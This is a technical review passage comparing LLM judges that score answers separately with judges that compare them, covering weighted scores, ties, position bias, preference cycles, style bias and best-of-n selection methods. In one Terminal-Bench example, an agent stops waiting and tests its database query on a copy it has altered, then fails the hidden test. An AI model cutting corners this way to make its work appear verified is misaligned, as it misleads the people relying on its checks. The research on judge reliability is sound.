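Scoring each text on its own ranked the texts at least as well as comparing them did, and it needs only one judgement per text. This contradicts the general claim that models can order things only by seeing them together. However, the result may not carry over to mathematics or code, because the tone of an advert is apparent from the advert itself, whereas a wrong solution may look sound until another one contradicts it.

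The scores measured distances between texts less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama's typical error was 0.25 to 0.30 when it scored texts singly and 0.15 to 0.20 when it compared them. Llama gave its most likely score such a high probability that averaging hardly changed the result, and its negativity scores stayed bunched near 0, 0.9 and 1. The reference scores also came from comparisons, which may have favoured comparison.

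Girrbach and colleagues similarly found that replacing whole-number scores with the weighted mean broke ties between responses but didn't bring the scores closer to the raters' scale. With Phi-4 as the judge, the change raised average accuracy at picking the preferred response from 74% to 80%. But on benchmarks where people or GPT-4 had rated single responses, Phi-4's average correlation with those ratings was 0.59 with either method. Llama's average correlation went from 0.61 to 0.60.

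Using the weighted mean can also make the scores worse. It lowered Qwen3-14B's result on the pairs from 74% to 64%. When the model ranked responses from 22 models to the same prompts, its correlation with a ranking by GPT-5-Mini dropped from 0.40 to −0.15. Girrbach and colleagues could still recover the information from the model's internal activations. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations at the point where the model was about to write the score. The probe reached 78% on the pairs and a rank correlation of up to 0.46. However, it needs training examples of better and worse responses, so it does not show that the model can state a good score unaided.

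### LLM-as-a-Verifier

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, built a full selection system on weighted scores. They used it mainly on agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. The record of one attempt is called a trajectory. For a task x and a trajectory τ, the score is

R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) · Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) · φ(v_g).

The innermost sum is the weighted mean, where each v_g is one of G score tokens, φ(v_g) is the number that token stands for, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token. The system repeats this K times for each of C criteria and averages the results. The standard version uses 20 score levels, eight repetitions and three criteria, giving 24 weighted means per trajectory in each comparison. The levels are letters, so each one takes a single token.

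The system rescales R to run from 0 to 1 and uses it as a trajectory's strength in the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that one trajectory beats another. Because two strengths can differ by at most 1, this probability never exceeds about 73%, even when one trajectory gets the top score and the other the bottom. The system adds up these numbers as partial wins in a tournament, and they are not calibrated chances of winning.

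To reduce the number of comparisons, the tournament first arranges the candidate trajectories in a random ring and compares neighbours. Each trajectory appears once in the first position and once in the second, which offsets position bias. The tournament then uses the leaders as pivots and compares every other trajectory only with them.

### What happens to the ties

Kwok and colleagues tested the scores on pairs of successful and failed trajectories from Terminal-Bench 2, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Ordinary whole-number scores tied in 26.7% of comparisons. Averaging 16 runs cut this to 5.5%, while weighted scores never tied. The weighted scores' accuracy rose from 73.1% with one score token to 77.5% with 20. Repeating the scoring raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%.

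In one pair that shows the effect of weighting, two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results. The other stopped waiting and tested its query on a copy of the database that it had altered, and the query failed the hidden test. Gemini detected the difference but described it in mild terms such as "slightly cleaner". Kwok and colleagues repeated the judgement 100 times.

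| Score | Right order | Tie | Wrong order | Right if a coin breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number, 1–5 | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56 |
| Weighted mean, 1–5 | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69 |
| Weighted mean, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77 |

The jump from 12 to 69 exaggerates the improvement, because a system that must choose would have to break the 88 ties. Breaking them at random would give about 56 correct choices, so weighting on the same scale adds about 13. Weighting also orders the pair wrongly 31 times, while the whole-number scores never do, so the whole-number scores are safer on this pair for a system that should act only on clear differences. Repeating the whole-number scoring also works well. If the runs are independent and keep the same rates, averaging 16 of them would put the right trajectory ahead 87% of the time and leave a tie otherwise.

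Counting ties as failures matters even more in the test with GPT-5.5. Its token probabilities are not available, so Kwok and colleagues passed its written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used Gemini's probabilities to compute weighted scores. Accuracy rose from 74.9% with GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores to 80.1% with the weighted scores. But they counted a comparison as correct only if the successful trajectory scored strictly higher, and 10.9% of GPT-5.5's comparisons were ties. Breaking those ties with a coin flip would have given about 80.4%. With 16 runs, the figures are 81.6% for the coin flip and 81.2% for the weighted scores. On this test, the weighted scores did no better than chance at resolving ties. Wang and colleagues gave ties half credit, so this objection does not apply to their gains.

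### Selection results, and what they compare

The system improved the final choice on several benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of tasks per attempt, and choosing among five attempts raised this to 86.5%. At least one of the five attempts succeeded on 92.1% of tasks, so perfect selection would have added another 5.6 points. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in simulated health records, selection raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 70.2% to 73.3%.

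On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of fixing real software bugs, the candidates came from three different models. They averaged 76.1%, selection reached 78.2%, and a perfect judge would have reached 84.4%. But Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three, scored 76.8% by itself, so selection gained 1.4 points over always using that model.

In a larger test with 20 attempts per task, a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Comparing every pair raised the success rate to 67.4%, using 13,111 comparisons. The tournament with nine pivots reached 67.1% with 9,630 comparisons, and the pairwise method of Singh and colleagues peaked at 65.9% with 7,000.

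None of these results shows that isolated scores work, because the judge scores trajectories jointly. The formula gives the probabilities as p(v_g | x, c, τ), as if they depended on one trajectory, but the prompt contains two trajectories and asks for a score for each. The same trajectory can receive different scores when paired with different opponents, and the judge can use each trajectory in a pair to find faults in the other.

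The comparisons with pointwise judges also do not isolate the cause of the improvement. On problems from the AIME mathematics contest, an ordinary pointwise judge raised accuracy from 71.5% to 83.3%, and LLM-as-a-Verifier raised it to 90.0%. The two methods differ both in how many answers the prompt contains and in how they read the score. To separate these effects, researchers need weighted scores from both kinds of prompt.

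Wang and colleagues ran that comparison, using the same judges and the weighted mean throughout. These are the results without written reasoning.

| Judge | RewardBench, alone | RewardBench, joint | MT-Bench, alone | MT-Bench, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 87.6% | 83.2% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 71.0% | 74.0% | 80.4% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 70.8% | 81.6% | 80.9% |

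Seeing both responses helped two of the four judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat responses, and none of them on RewardBench. A better method of reading a judge's scores can therefore remove much of the apparent advantage of comparison, at least when the task is to predict which chat response people prefer. This may not hold for long agent trajectories, and Kwok and colleagues did not test weighted scores for trajectories shown alone.

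### Criteria, examples and reference answers

Changing what the prompt contains can sometimes supply knowledge that the judge lacks, which a better reading of the probabilities cannot do. Kwok and colleagues split the question "is this trajectory correct?" into whether it meets every requirement, whether its final output has the expected form, and whether its logs are free of errors. Each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and averaging all three gave 78.3%. Separate questions prevent the judge from focusing on whichever feature stands out, which a broad question allows. Averaging three scores also reduces random error, which may account for part of the gain.

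Scored examples show the judge how to use the scale. In the study of political texts, five examples raised Qwen-2.5-7B's rank correlation for fear of immigration from 0.63 to 0.81. Licht and colleagues also tried examples chosen to represent particular points on the scale, but these did not consistently beat random ones.

A judge can score a single answer more accurately when it has a reference answer to check it against. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had judges rate single responses from 1 to 5, then checked whether the response people preferred got the higher score. For 11 open models, a reference written by GPT-4o raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%, with gains on all five datasets. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 improved less, from 80.0% to 81.7%, and got slightly worse on one dataset.

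The same 11 models reached 72.3% when they compared two responses directly without a reference, using the prompt that Shi and colleagues adapted for pointwise scoring. So adding a reference helped isolated scoring slightly more than switching to comparison did. Making both changes helped more than either alone, bringing the models to 79.1%.

The effect of a reference depends on its quality and on how the prompt uses it. In the comparison tests, an earlier prompt that included the reference but gave little guidance on using it reached only 74.0%. The better prompt told the judge to check facts against the reference and to mark down extra material. When Llama-3.1-70B compared responses, its accuracy was 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with one from a weak 7-billion-parameter model and 85.6% with one from GPT-4o.

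A judge given a reference answer judges a response partly by comparison, because it can check the response against a second answer that it can assume is good. Unlike a rival candidate, the reference stays the same for every response to that question, and it can expose an error that all the candidates share.

### Good overall correlation, poor choices

Researchers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across a whole dataset, but this can misrepresent how well the judge chooses among answers to one question. A judge might give 9 to every answer to an easy question and 3 to every answer to a hard one. If answers to easy questions are better, its scores will correlate well with quality, even though it can't tell apart two answers to the same question.

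Landesberg found a milder version of this in a test of 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The GPT-5 judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Subtracting each prompt's average score lowered the correlation to 0.27, and choosing the response the judge scored highest achieved only 21.0% of the possible gain over random choice. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Most of the overall agreement was therefore about which prompts had good responses, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt.

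The gap appeared for all five judges in a second test on 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 captured more than two-thirds of the possible gain when it scored responses separately, so the format doesn't inherently cause poor selection. Weak candidates can also inflate a judge's results. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt of the main test, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the captured gain to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the original four responses apart.

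### Faults in the reading and faults in the judgement

A tie alone doesn't show whether the judge saw no difference between two responses or saw one that its scores were too coarse to record. In the main test, 67% of pairs from the same prompt had equal scores. Landesberg took 3,662 tied pairs whose reference scores differed and asked the judge to compare the responses directly. It named a winner in 97.9% of them, and 78.5% of its choices were right. Landesberg attributes much of the tie problem to coarse scores that hid a preference the judge already had. But the direct comparison put both responses in one prompt, so the judge may have formed the preference only then.

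Repeating the separate scores avoids this problem, because the judge still sees one response at a time. Landesberg averaged five scores per response on 500 prompts. Ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. As far as five runs could show, the preferences hidden by the ties were not much more accurate than the original scores. Wang and colleagues found much more useful information in tied scores, so the balance between the two kinds of fault depends on the judge and the task.

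When answers tie on their most likely score but their probability-weighted means usually rank the better one higher, the problem is how the score is read from the model's output. Finer scales and averaging over the probabilities can correct this with little extra work. Unstable scores are partly the same problem, because drawing a score at random adds noise that the weighted mean removes. If the means rank the answers no better than chance, or confidently put a wrong answer first, the problem is the model's judgement. Adding a reference, better criteria or another answer to the prompt may then help.

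The high score for the wrong HMMT solution came from faulty judgement rather than rounding. The solution averaged almost 10 over runs in which the judge saw it alone, which means the judge gave low scores very little probability. Such an average estimates the probability-weighted mean, so calculating that mean directly from the judge's score probabilities would have given nearly the same number.

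## What a preference between two answers measures

Researchers who use language models as judges generally think well of comparisons. *Who can we trust?* (2026), a paper on combining the verdicts of several judges, describes comparisons as "more stable and better aligned with human judgments than absolute scoring". Stability and alignment with human judgments are separate properties, since a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

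### Repeating and reversing a comparison

*The Coin Flip Judge?* tested the stability of two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, with 29 questions on subjects such as coding, writing and ethics. Each question had two fixed responses, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Each judge compared the two responses 50 times, in random order, and also scored each response 50 times by itself. The flip rate is the share of the 50 comparisons that differ from the most common verdict. It averaged 13.6%, but instability was concentrated in a minority of questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while each judge had flip rates above 20% on eight of the 29 questions. The highest rate was 56%. Rates above 50% are possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

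Both judges are small, older models from one company, and the study chose closely matched responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Flip rates should be lower when one answer is clearly better. Flip rates also fell to 2.8% and 7.9% when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was set to zero. A repeatable verdict can still depend on incidental details, since rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests.

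The judges kept naming winners although their average scores for the two responses barely differed. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices exaggerate differences in quality. The judges may also have detected small differences that the scores are too coarse to record. The study had no independent verdict on which response was better, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. The separate scores also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points when the same response was scored repeatedly. The larger of the two judges' average gaps was 0.36 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, separate scoring would put two responses whose true scores differ by that much in the wrong order about 34% of the time. Comparisons were probably more repeatable than separate scores on these close pairs.

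Taking the majority of repeated votes makes a judge's verdict more consistent. A single comparison matched the 50-vote majority 86.6% of the time, and a majority of 11 votes matched it 95% of the time. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 votes to reach 90% agreement. These figures measure agreement with the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

The study also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 72% of questions. However, the response labelled first always came from GPT-4o-mini, so a preference for its own output could explain the result. *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) tested position bias more directly by having six models compare texts in both orders. GPT-4.1 mini compared pairs drawn from 100 famous short poems, and on 39% of the pairs it chose a different poem when the order was reversed.

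Li estimates that this judge has an error rate of 13%, based on how far the poems' win totals depart from those of a perfect ranking. The estimate assumes the same error rate ε for every pair. Under that assumption, the judge should contradict itself on

2ε(1 − ε) = 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 ≈ 23%

of pairs, well below the observed 39%. A likely explanation is that the judge errs often on close pairs and rarely on clear ones. Errors between neighbours in a ranking do little damage to the ranking as a whole, so the win totals make the judge look more reliable than its individual verdicts are.

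Position bias can change direction with the layout of the prompt, according to *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), which also found that neither putting the article first nor putting the summaries first worked best for every judge. The usual remedy is to run each comparison with the two answers in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as ties. This doubles the number of judgements and records no preference for the pairs on which the judge was least reliable.

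### Answers that look better than they are

A judge may also give the same verdict in both orders because one answer has an appealing but irrelevant feature. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two chat responses each judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, and told it to leave the facts and mistakes unchanged. The table shows how often the rewritten response won, averaged over the three styles.

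| Judge | Flips, separate scores | Flips, direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 8.9% | 32.3% |

Direct comparisons flipped about 35% of the time and separate scores about 9%. The larger models were no more resistant than the smaller ones. Some flips may have been justified, though, because o3-mini, which edited the responses, was a much stronger writer than several of the models that wrote them.

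Separate scores can also appear robust because they are insensitive, since a judge that gives every response the same score will never change its verdict. In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of responses that followed all their formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. Separate scores tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, while direct comparisons tied on only 2% to 7%. The ties were correct here, but so many of them suggest that the scores might miss real differences too.

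A further test makes it unlikely that insensitivity explains the whole gap. Researchers paired a response that followed three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or all three. Direct comparison and separate scoring both usually identified the better response. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate, especially if that response had broken only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate scoring hardly changed. However, formatting instructions are easy to check one at a time, and a judge may have no such checklist for an essay or a research idea.

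Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found a similar weakness on 319 adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks polished but doesn't do what the user asked. They also used ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. Their remedy, PRePair, has the judge analyse each answer in a separate prompt and then compare the two using both analyses. The table shows how often each method matched the human preference.

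| Judge | Adversarial, separate | Adversarial, direct | Adversarial, PRePair | Ordinary, separate | Ordinary, direct | Ordinary, PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

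Separate scoring did better on adversarial pairs, and direct comparison did better on ordinary ones. But the researchers used probability-weighted means for the adversarial pairs and plain ratings, which tie far more often, for the ordinary pairs. This probably exaggerates the advantage of comparison on ordinary pairs. When Wang and colleagues used weighted means for both formats on MT-Bench, GPT-4o did only 3.6 points better with both responses in the prompt, compared with the 17-point gap here.

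The adversarial result is harder to attribute to how scores are read. Jeong and colleagues examined 100 wrong verdicts that included the judge's reasoning. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw in the worse answer but gave it too little weight. Having the judge analyze each answer in a separate prompt reduces this problem, perhaps because it has to assess whether each answer does its job before it sees which one is more appealing. Asking for both analyses in a single prompt helped GPT-4o-mini much less, raising its accuracy from 68.0% to 68.7%, compared with 78.1% with separate prompts.

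*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested PRePair and 14 other methods with 25 open models. PRePair had the best average, but it ranked only seventh when each method was used with the model that suited it best. So it seems to help weaker judges most, which fits the small gain for GPT-4o in the table. On the same adversarial pairs, Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's direct comparisons were right only 36.4% of the time, much worse than guessing.

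### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose three answers each have a value from 1 to 3 for accuracy, clarity and brevity, and a judge comparing any two of them prefers the one that is better on more of these qualities.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a judge prefers answer A to B for its accuracy and brevity, B to C for its accuracy and clarity, and C to A for its clarity and brevity. Each preference is reasonable, but no ranking agrees with all three, so the preferences are intransitive. In a knockout tournament, whichever answer sits out the first round will win. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same strength and predicts a 50% chance in each match, although this judge would return the same verdict every time. Scoring the answers separately can't produce a cycle as long as each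 answer's score stays the same.

Cycles can also come from noise. If a judge decides three comparisons by flipping coins, two of the eight equally likely sets of results are cycles. Pure guessing therefore produces cycles 25% of the time, which is a useful baseline for the measured rates.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in AlpacaEval, a test that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their responses to those of one baseline model. They showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models' responses were intransitive on 4.0% of instructions when the models differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% however similar the models were, which is close to the rate expected from guessing. The order of the responses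 affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts on more than 96% of instructions.

GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where swapping the order of the answers changed none of its verdicts, so position bias was not the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs, much as in the example above.

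More recent measurements vary with the judge and the material:

- *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found cycles in only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples, depending on the judge. Yet between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle, and on the worst document 30.4% of the triples were cycles.
- *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which used long answers to questions, reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It treats a triple as untestable if the first two comparisons already rule out a cycle, so these rates are probably higher than a count of all triples would give.
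- In the 2026 study of summaries, at most 1.7% of triples formed cycles once the researchers had set aside verdicts that depended on order.

Outright cycles are therefore fairly rare for capable judges and cluster on particular documents. A subtler inconsistency may be more common. Suppose a judge prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. It should then prefer A to C at least 70% of the time if its choices come from one underlying order plus random noise of the same kind for every item, as in the Bradley–Terry model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that every language model it tested broke this rule by more than such noise could explain. One of its datasets consists of moral dilemmas, so the result may not carry over to judgements of whether an answer is correct. If it does, the votes will not fit a single scale, however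 many are collected.

A model's preference between two answers can also depend on the other answers in the prompt. Tripathi and colleagues asked two Llama 3 models to rank three responses, then replaced one response and asked again. The order of the two unchanged responses reversed in 7% to 17% of cases.

### Side-by-side ratings and separate ratings

*MENLO*, the study of native-like responses in 47 languages, offers evidence in favour of comparison. Eight judges rated responses from 1 to 5 using detailed written criteria. One version of the prompt showed them a single response, another added three graded examples, and a third showed them both responses to the same question to score jointly. The researchers inferred preferences from the ratings, allowing ties. The table shows how often those preferences matched the human ones for four of the judges.

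| Judge | One response | One response and three examples | Both responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.5% | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.4% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| o3 | 45.1% | 44.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 44.0% | 59.2% |

The examples hardly helped the judges order responses, but seeing a second, ungraded response helped a great deal. On average across the eight judges, preferences were 15.1 points more accurate when the judges saw both responses than when they saw one response with examples. Their ratings were also more accurate, by 5.5 points on Macro-F1.

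But the human raters had also seen both responses side by side. If the contrast influenced their ratings, a judge that saw the same contrast could reproduce those ratings more easily. The separate ratings were whole numbers, which produce many ties. Neither point is likely to explain the whole gap, but together they make it hard to tell how much the judges' assessment of each response improved.

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, November 2026) tested 12 open models on replies that challenge hateful messages. Each model judged four qualities, such as relevance and coherence, under three kinds of prompt, for a total of 144 tests. The models compared pairs of replies directly and also scored each reply alone, and the researchers converted the scores into preferences. Neither method agreed with the experts significantly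 better than the other, whether the replies answered the same message (p = 0.073) or different ones (p = 0.188).

Individual models differed widely within that overall result. In nearly all their tests, several gave every reply the same score, which produced only ties. Where scores varied, they could agree with the experts more closely than direct comparisons did. When Qwen 2.5 72B judged the coherence of replies to the same message, its scores had an agreement of 0.35 with the experts, compared with 0.25 for its direct comparisons, a statistically significant difference. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

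In Alali and colleagues' study, experts scored each reply separately, and the researchers derived the correct preferences from those scores. About half of the pairs of replies to the same message were ties, which favors a method that often produces ties. The study found no advantage for comparison, but *MENLO*, which took its labels from people who saw both responses, found that comparison did better. How people produced the labels may therefore influence which format appears more accurate. Tasks with objectively correct answers avoid this problem.

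### Ranking models by their wins

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ranked 10 to 27 models by accuracy on each of five benchmarks with known answers, covering academic questions, school mathematics, reasoning and short factual questions. They then hid the correct answers from a judge, GPT-OSS-20B, asked it which of two models' answers was more likely to be correct, and turned its choices into a second ranking with the Bradley–Terry model.

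On four of the five benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two rankings was above 0.9, and only 6% to 9% of pairs of models were in the wrong order. The exception was SimpleQA, the set of factual questions, where 20% of pairs were in the wrong order. The judge itself answers only 4.9% of these questions correctly. But when it marked each answer separately as correct or incorrect, 38.2% of pairs were in the wrong order, compared with an average of 50% for a random ranking.

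Comparison helped three of the four weak judges on SimpleQA, all but Gemma 3 27B. With stronger judges, separate verdicts did about as well. When o3 was the judge, rankings from comparisons had an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.81 with the accuracy rankings across all five benchmarks, and rankings from separate verdicts averaged 0.85. The comparisons also used more computing power, since the researchers collected roughly two to five of them for every separate verdict.

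How can a judge that barely knows the subject rank models so well? Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B answers 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. Only A is right on 28% of questions, and only B is right on 18%. On the other 54%, both are right or both are wrong. Suppose the judge picks the right answer 75% of the time when there is exactly one, and otherwise guesses. Model A's chance of winning a single comparison is

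0.28 × 0.75 + 0.18 × 0.25 + 0.54 × 0.50 = 52.5%.

A single verdict therefore gives almost no evidence about which model is better. But over many questions, random errors cancel and A's small advantage remains. The next table shows the chance that A wins more comparisons than B. It also shows how that chance changes if style leads the judge to choose one model's answer 60% of the time, instead of 50%, when both answers are right or both are wrong.

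| Questions | No style bias | Style favours A | Style favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| 100 | 69% | 95% | 28% |
| 500 | 87% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 98.7% | over 99.9% | 0.5% |

Asking more questions averages out noise, but if the judge consistently favours the weaker model, it also makes the wrong ranking more likely. The same averaging explains why Xu and colleagues found intransitive preferences on individual instructions but no cycles between whole models when they balanced the order of responses. Averaging also reduces noise in separate scores, so the reliability of a large ranking doesn't come from whether the prompt asks for a comparison or a score.

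In Remeli and Hardt's experiments, the more accurate models seem to have benefited from their style. About 58% of the comparisons involved two right or two wrong answers, yet a ranking based only on those pairs still correlated with accuracy at 0.68. One reason was that less accurate models more often kept repeating themselves after giving their final answer, which Remeli and Hardt call echo. Adding repetition to the first answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29% when both answers were right or both wrong. When only one answer was right, repetition had no clear effect.

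So the rankings were correct partly because untidy answers tended to come from weaker models. A developer could tidy a model's answers without making them more accurate, and the study did not test models designed to win comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind on MT-Bench by making the responses of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose considerably in the ranking from direct comparisons and moved less in the ranking from separate scores.

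When every model is compared with the same opponent, the ranking can depend on which opponent is chosen. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking. Comparing all the models with each other raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.950 to 0.964. Even then, the ranking cannot show what Remeli and Hardt call "collective incompetence", where every model fails at the task.

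### Where each format has the advantage

Comparison is most useful when the answers are honest attempts at the same task, the differences between them are small, and the judge has trouble deciding what a good answer should look like. It also works well for ranking models over hundreds of questions, because occasional reversals and cycles have little effect on the ranking. When the judge must choose among one model's solutions to a single problem, its mistakes can't average out over other questions.

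Scoring each answer separately is safer than comparing two answers when writers or models have an incentive to make answers look impressive, and when the judge can check explicit requirements one at a time. It also lets two equally good answers get the same score, but this is useful only if answers that differ in quality get different scores. Ignoring irrelevant features doesn't help much if a judge gives nearly every answer the same score, as several of the counterspeech judges did.

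Whether a judge scores answers separately or compares them seems to matter less for stronger judges when the task has a clear standard. On the adversarial pairs, separate scoring beat direct comparison by 16 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo but by only 2 with GPT-4o. On the factual questions, comparison had a large advantage with GPT-OSS-20B and almost none with o3. In *MENLO*, however, seeing both responses improved GPT-4.1's preferences as much as those of a 4-billion-parameter model. The second response may have remained so useful because native-like quality has no answer that a more knowledgeable judge can look for.

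## Choosing the best of a model's own answers

Researchers can compare the two formats more directly when a model chooses among its own solutions to one problem. They keep the model, the solutions and the rating scale the same and change only the number of solutions in the prompt. They then use hidden tests or an answer key to check whether the chosen solution is right.

Singh and colleagues ran this comparison with a selection method they call V1. They also trained a model to make such comparisons, but the results below come from prompting existing models.

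### How V1 picks a winner

The model first writes several solutions, usually 16. In the pointwise version, it rates each solution once from 1 to 10, and the software submits the highest-rated one. In V1, it rates them two at a time, and the higher-rated solution in each pair wins.

A 9 against a 3 is better evidence than a 7 against a 6, so V1 gives each comparison a weight that grows with the gap between the two ratings:

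wᵢⱼ = max(|rᵢ − rⱼ| / 9, 0.1)

A 10 against a 1 gets the full weight of 1, and the floor of 0.1 means that even a tie counts for something. Each solution's final score is its weighted share of wins,

μᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼvᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ,

where vᵢⱼ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Suppose a program beats one rival 9 to 3, loses to another 6 to 7 and ties with a third at 8. The weights are 0.67, 0.11 and 0.1, so μ is (0.67 + 0.05) / 0.88, or about 0.82. Without the weights, it would be 0.5.

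V1 collects absolute ratings, but its formula uses only the gap between the two programs' ratings. A program that wins 2 to 1 therefore gets the same credit as one that wins 10 to 9, even though ratings of 2 and 1 mean that both programs are probably wrong.

For 16 solutions, V1 uses 16, 32 or 48 prompts instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. It starts with random pairs and compares every solution with at least two others. The remaining comparisons follow the Swiss system from chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar records. After each round, V1 ranks the solutions by μ and pairs each one with a close neighbour, preferably one it has not yet been compared with. Close matches are expected to provide more information than those with a predictable winner.

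### What V1 gained

On CodeContests, a set of 165 programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 66.1% with separate ratings to 73.3% with V1, a gain of 12 problems. On HMMT mathematics, its accuracy rose by 10 points, or three problems out of 30. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a smaller model, gained 6.7 points on each set.

Singh and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight patches for each of 300 real bugs and feature requests in SWE-bench Lite. The first patch resolved the issue 26.3% of the time. Choosing a patch by separate ratings raised this to 28.3%, and choosing with V1 raised it to 33.3%, although the model couldn't run the patches or see the rest of the code.

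V1 helped most on hard problems. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench v6, another programming benchmark, a single attempt by GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 40.2% of the time, while the solution V1 chose succeeded 63.9% of the time. On easy problems, single attempts already succeeded 99.3% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement.

With its largest budget, V1 makes three times as many judging calls as the pointwise version, so the researchers also compared the methods at the same total of 64 calls. V1 wrote 16 solutions and made 48 comparisons, while the pointwise version wrote 32 solutions and rated each once. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, V1 averaged about 45% on the programming benchmarks and the pointwise version averaged about 33%. The extra calls were therefore more useful for comparisons than for more solutions, but the researchers' test doesn't show whether rating the same 16 solutions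 three times each would have closed the gap.

### Programs with perfect scores

One LiveCodeBench problem involved trading blocks of 0s and 1s in a string, and only one of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's 16 programs solved it. When each program was rated alone, the correct one got 8 out of 10, while one that mishandled the ends of the string got 10. In V1's tournament, the correct program won every comparison.

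A second problem was to determine whether a string contains a run of exactly k identical characters. Fourteen of the 16 programs were correct. When the model rated each program separately, it gave a 10 to all 14 and to one wrong program, which checked the last character inside the run instead of the first one after it. The software breaks ties by taking the earliest program, which was the wrong one. Singh and colleagues present this as a failure of pointwise scoring, but choosing at random among the tied programs would have picked a correct one 14 times in 15.

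The same rule can also succeed by luck. In a third problem, all 16 programs got a 10, and the earliest was the only correct one. V1 ranked it last and picked a program that counted a number twice if it appeared twice in the same stretch of the list.

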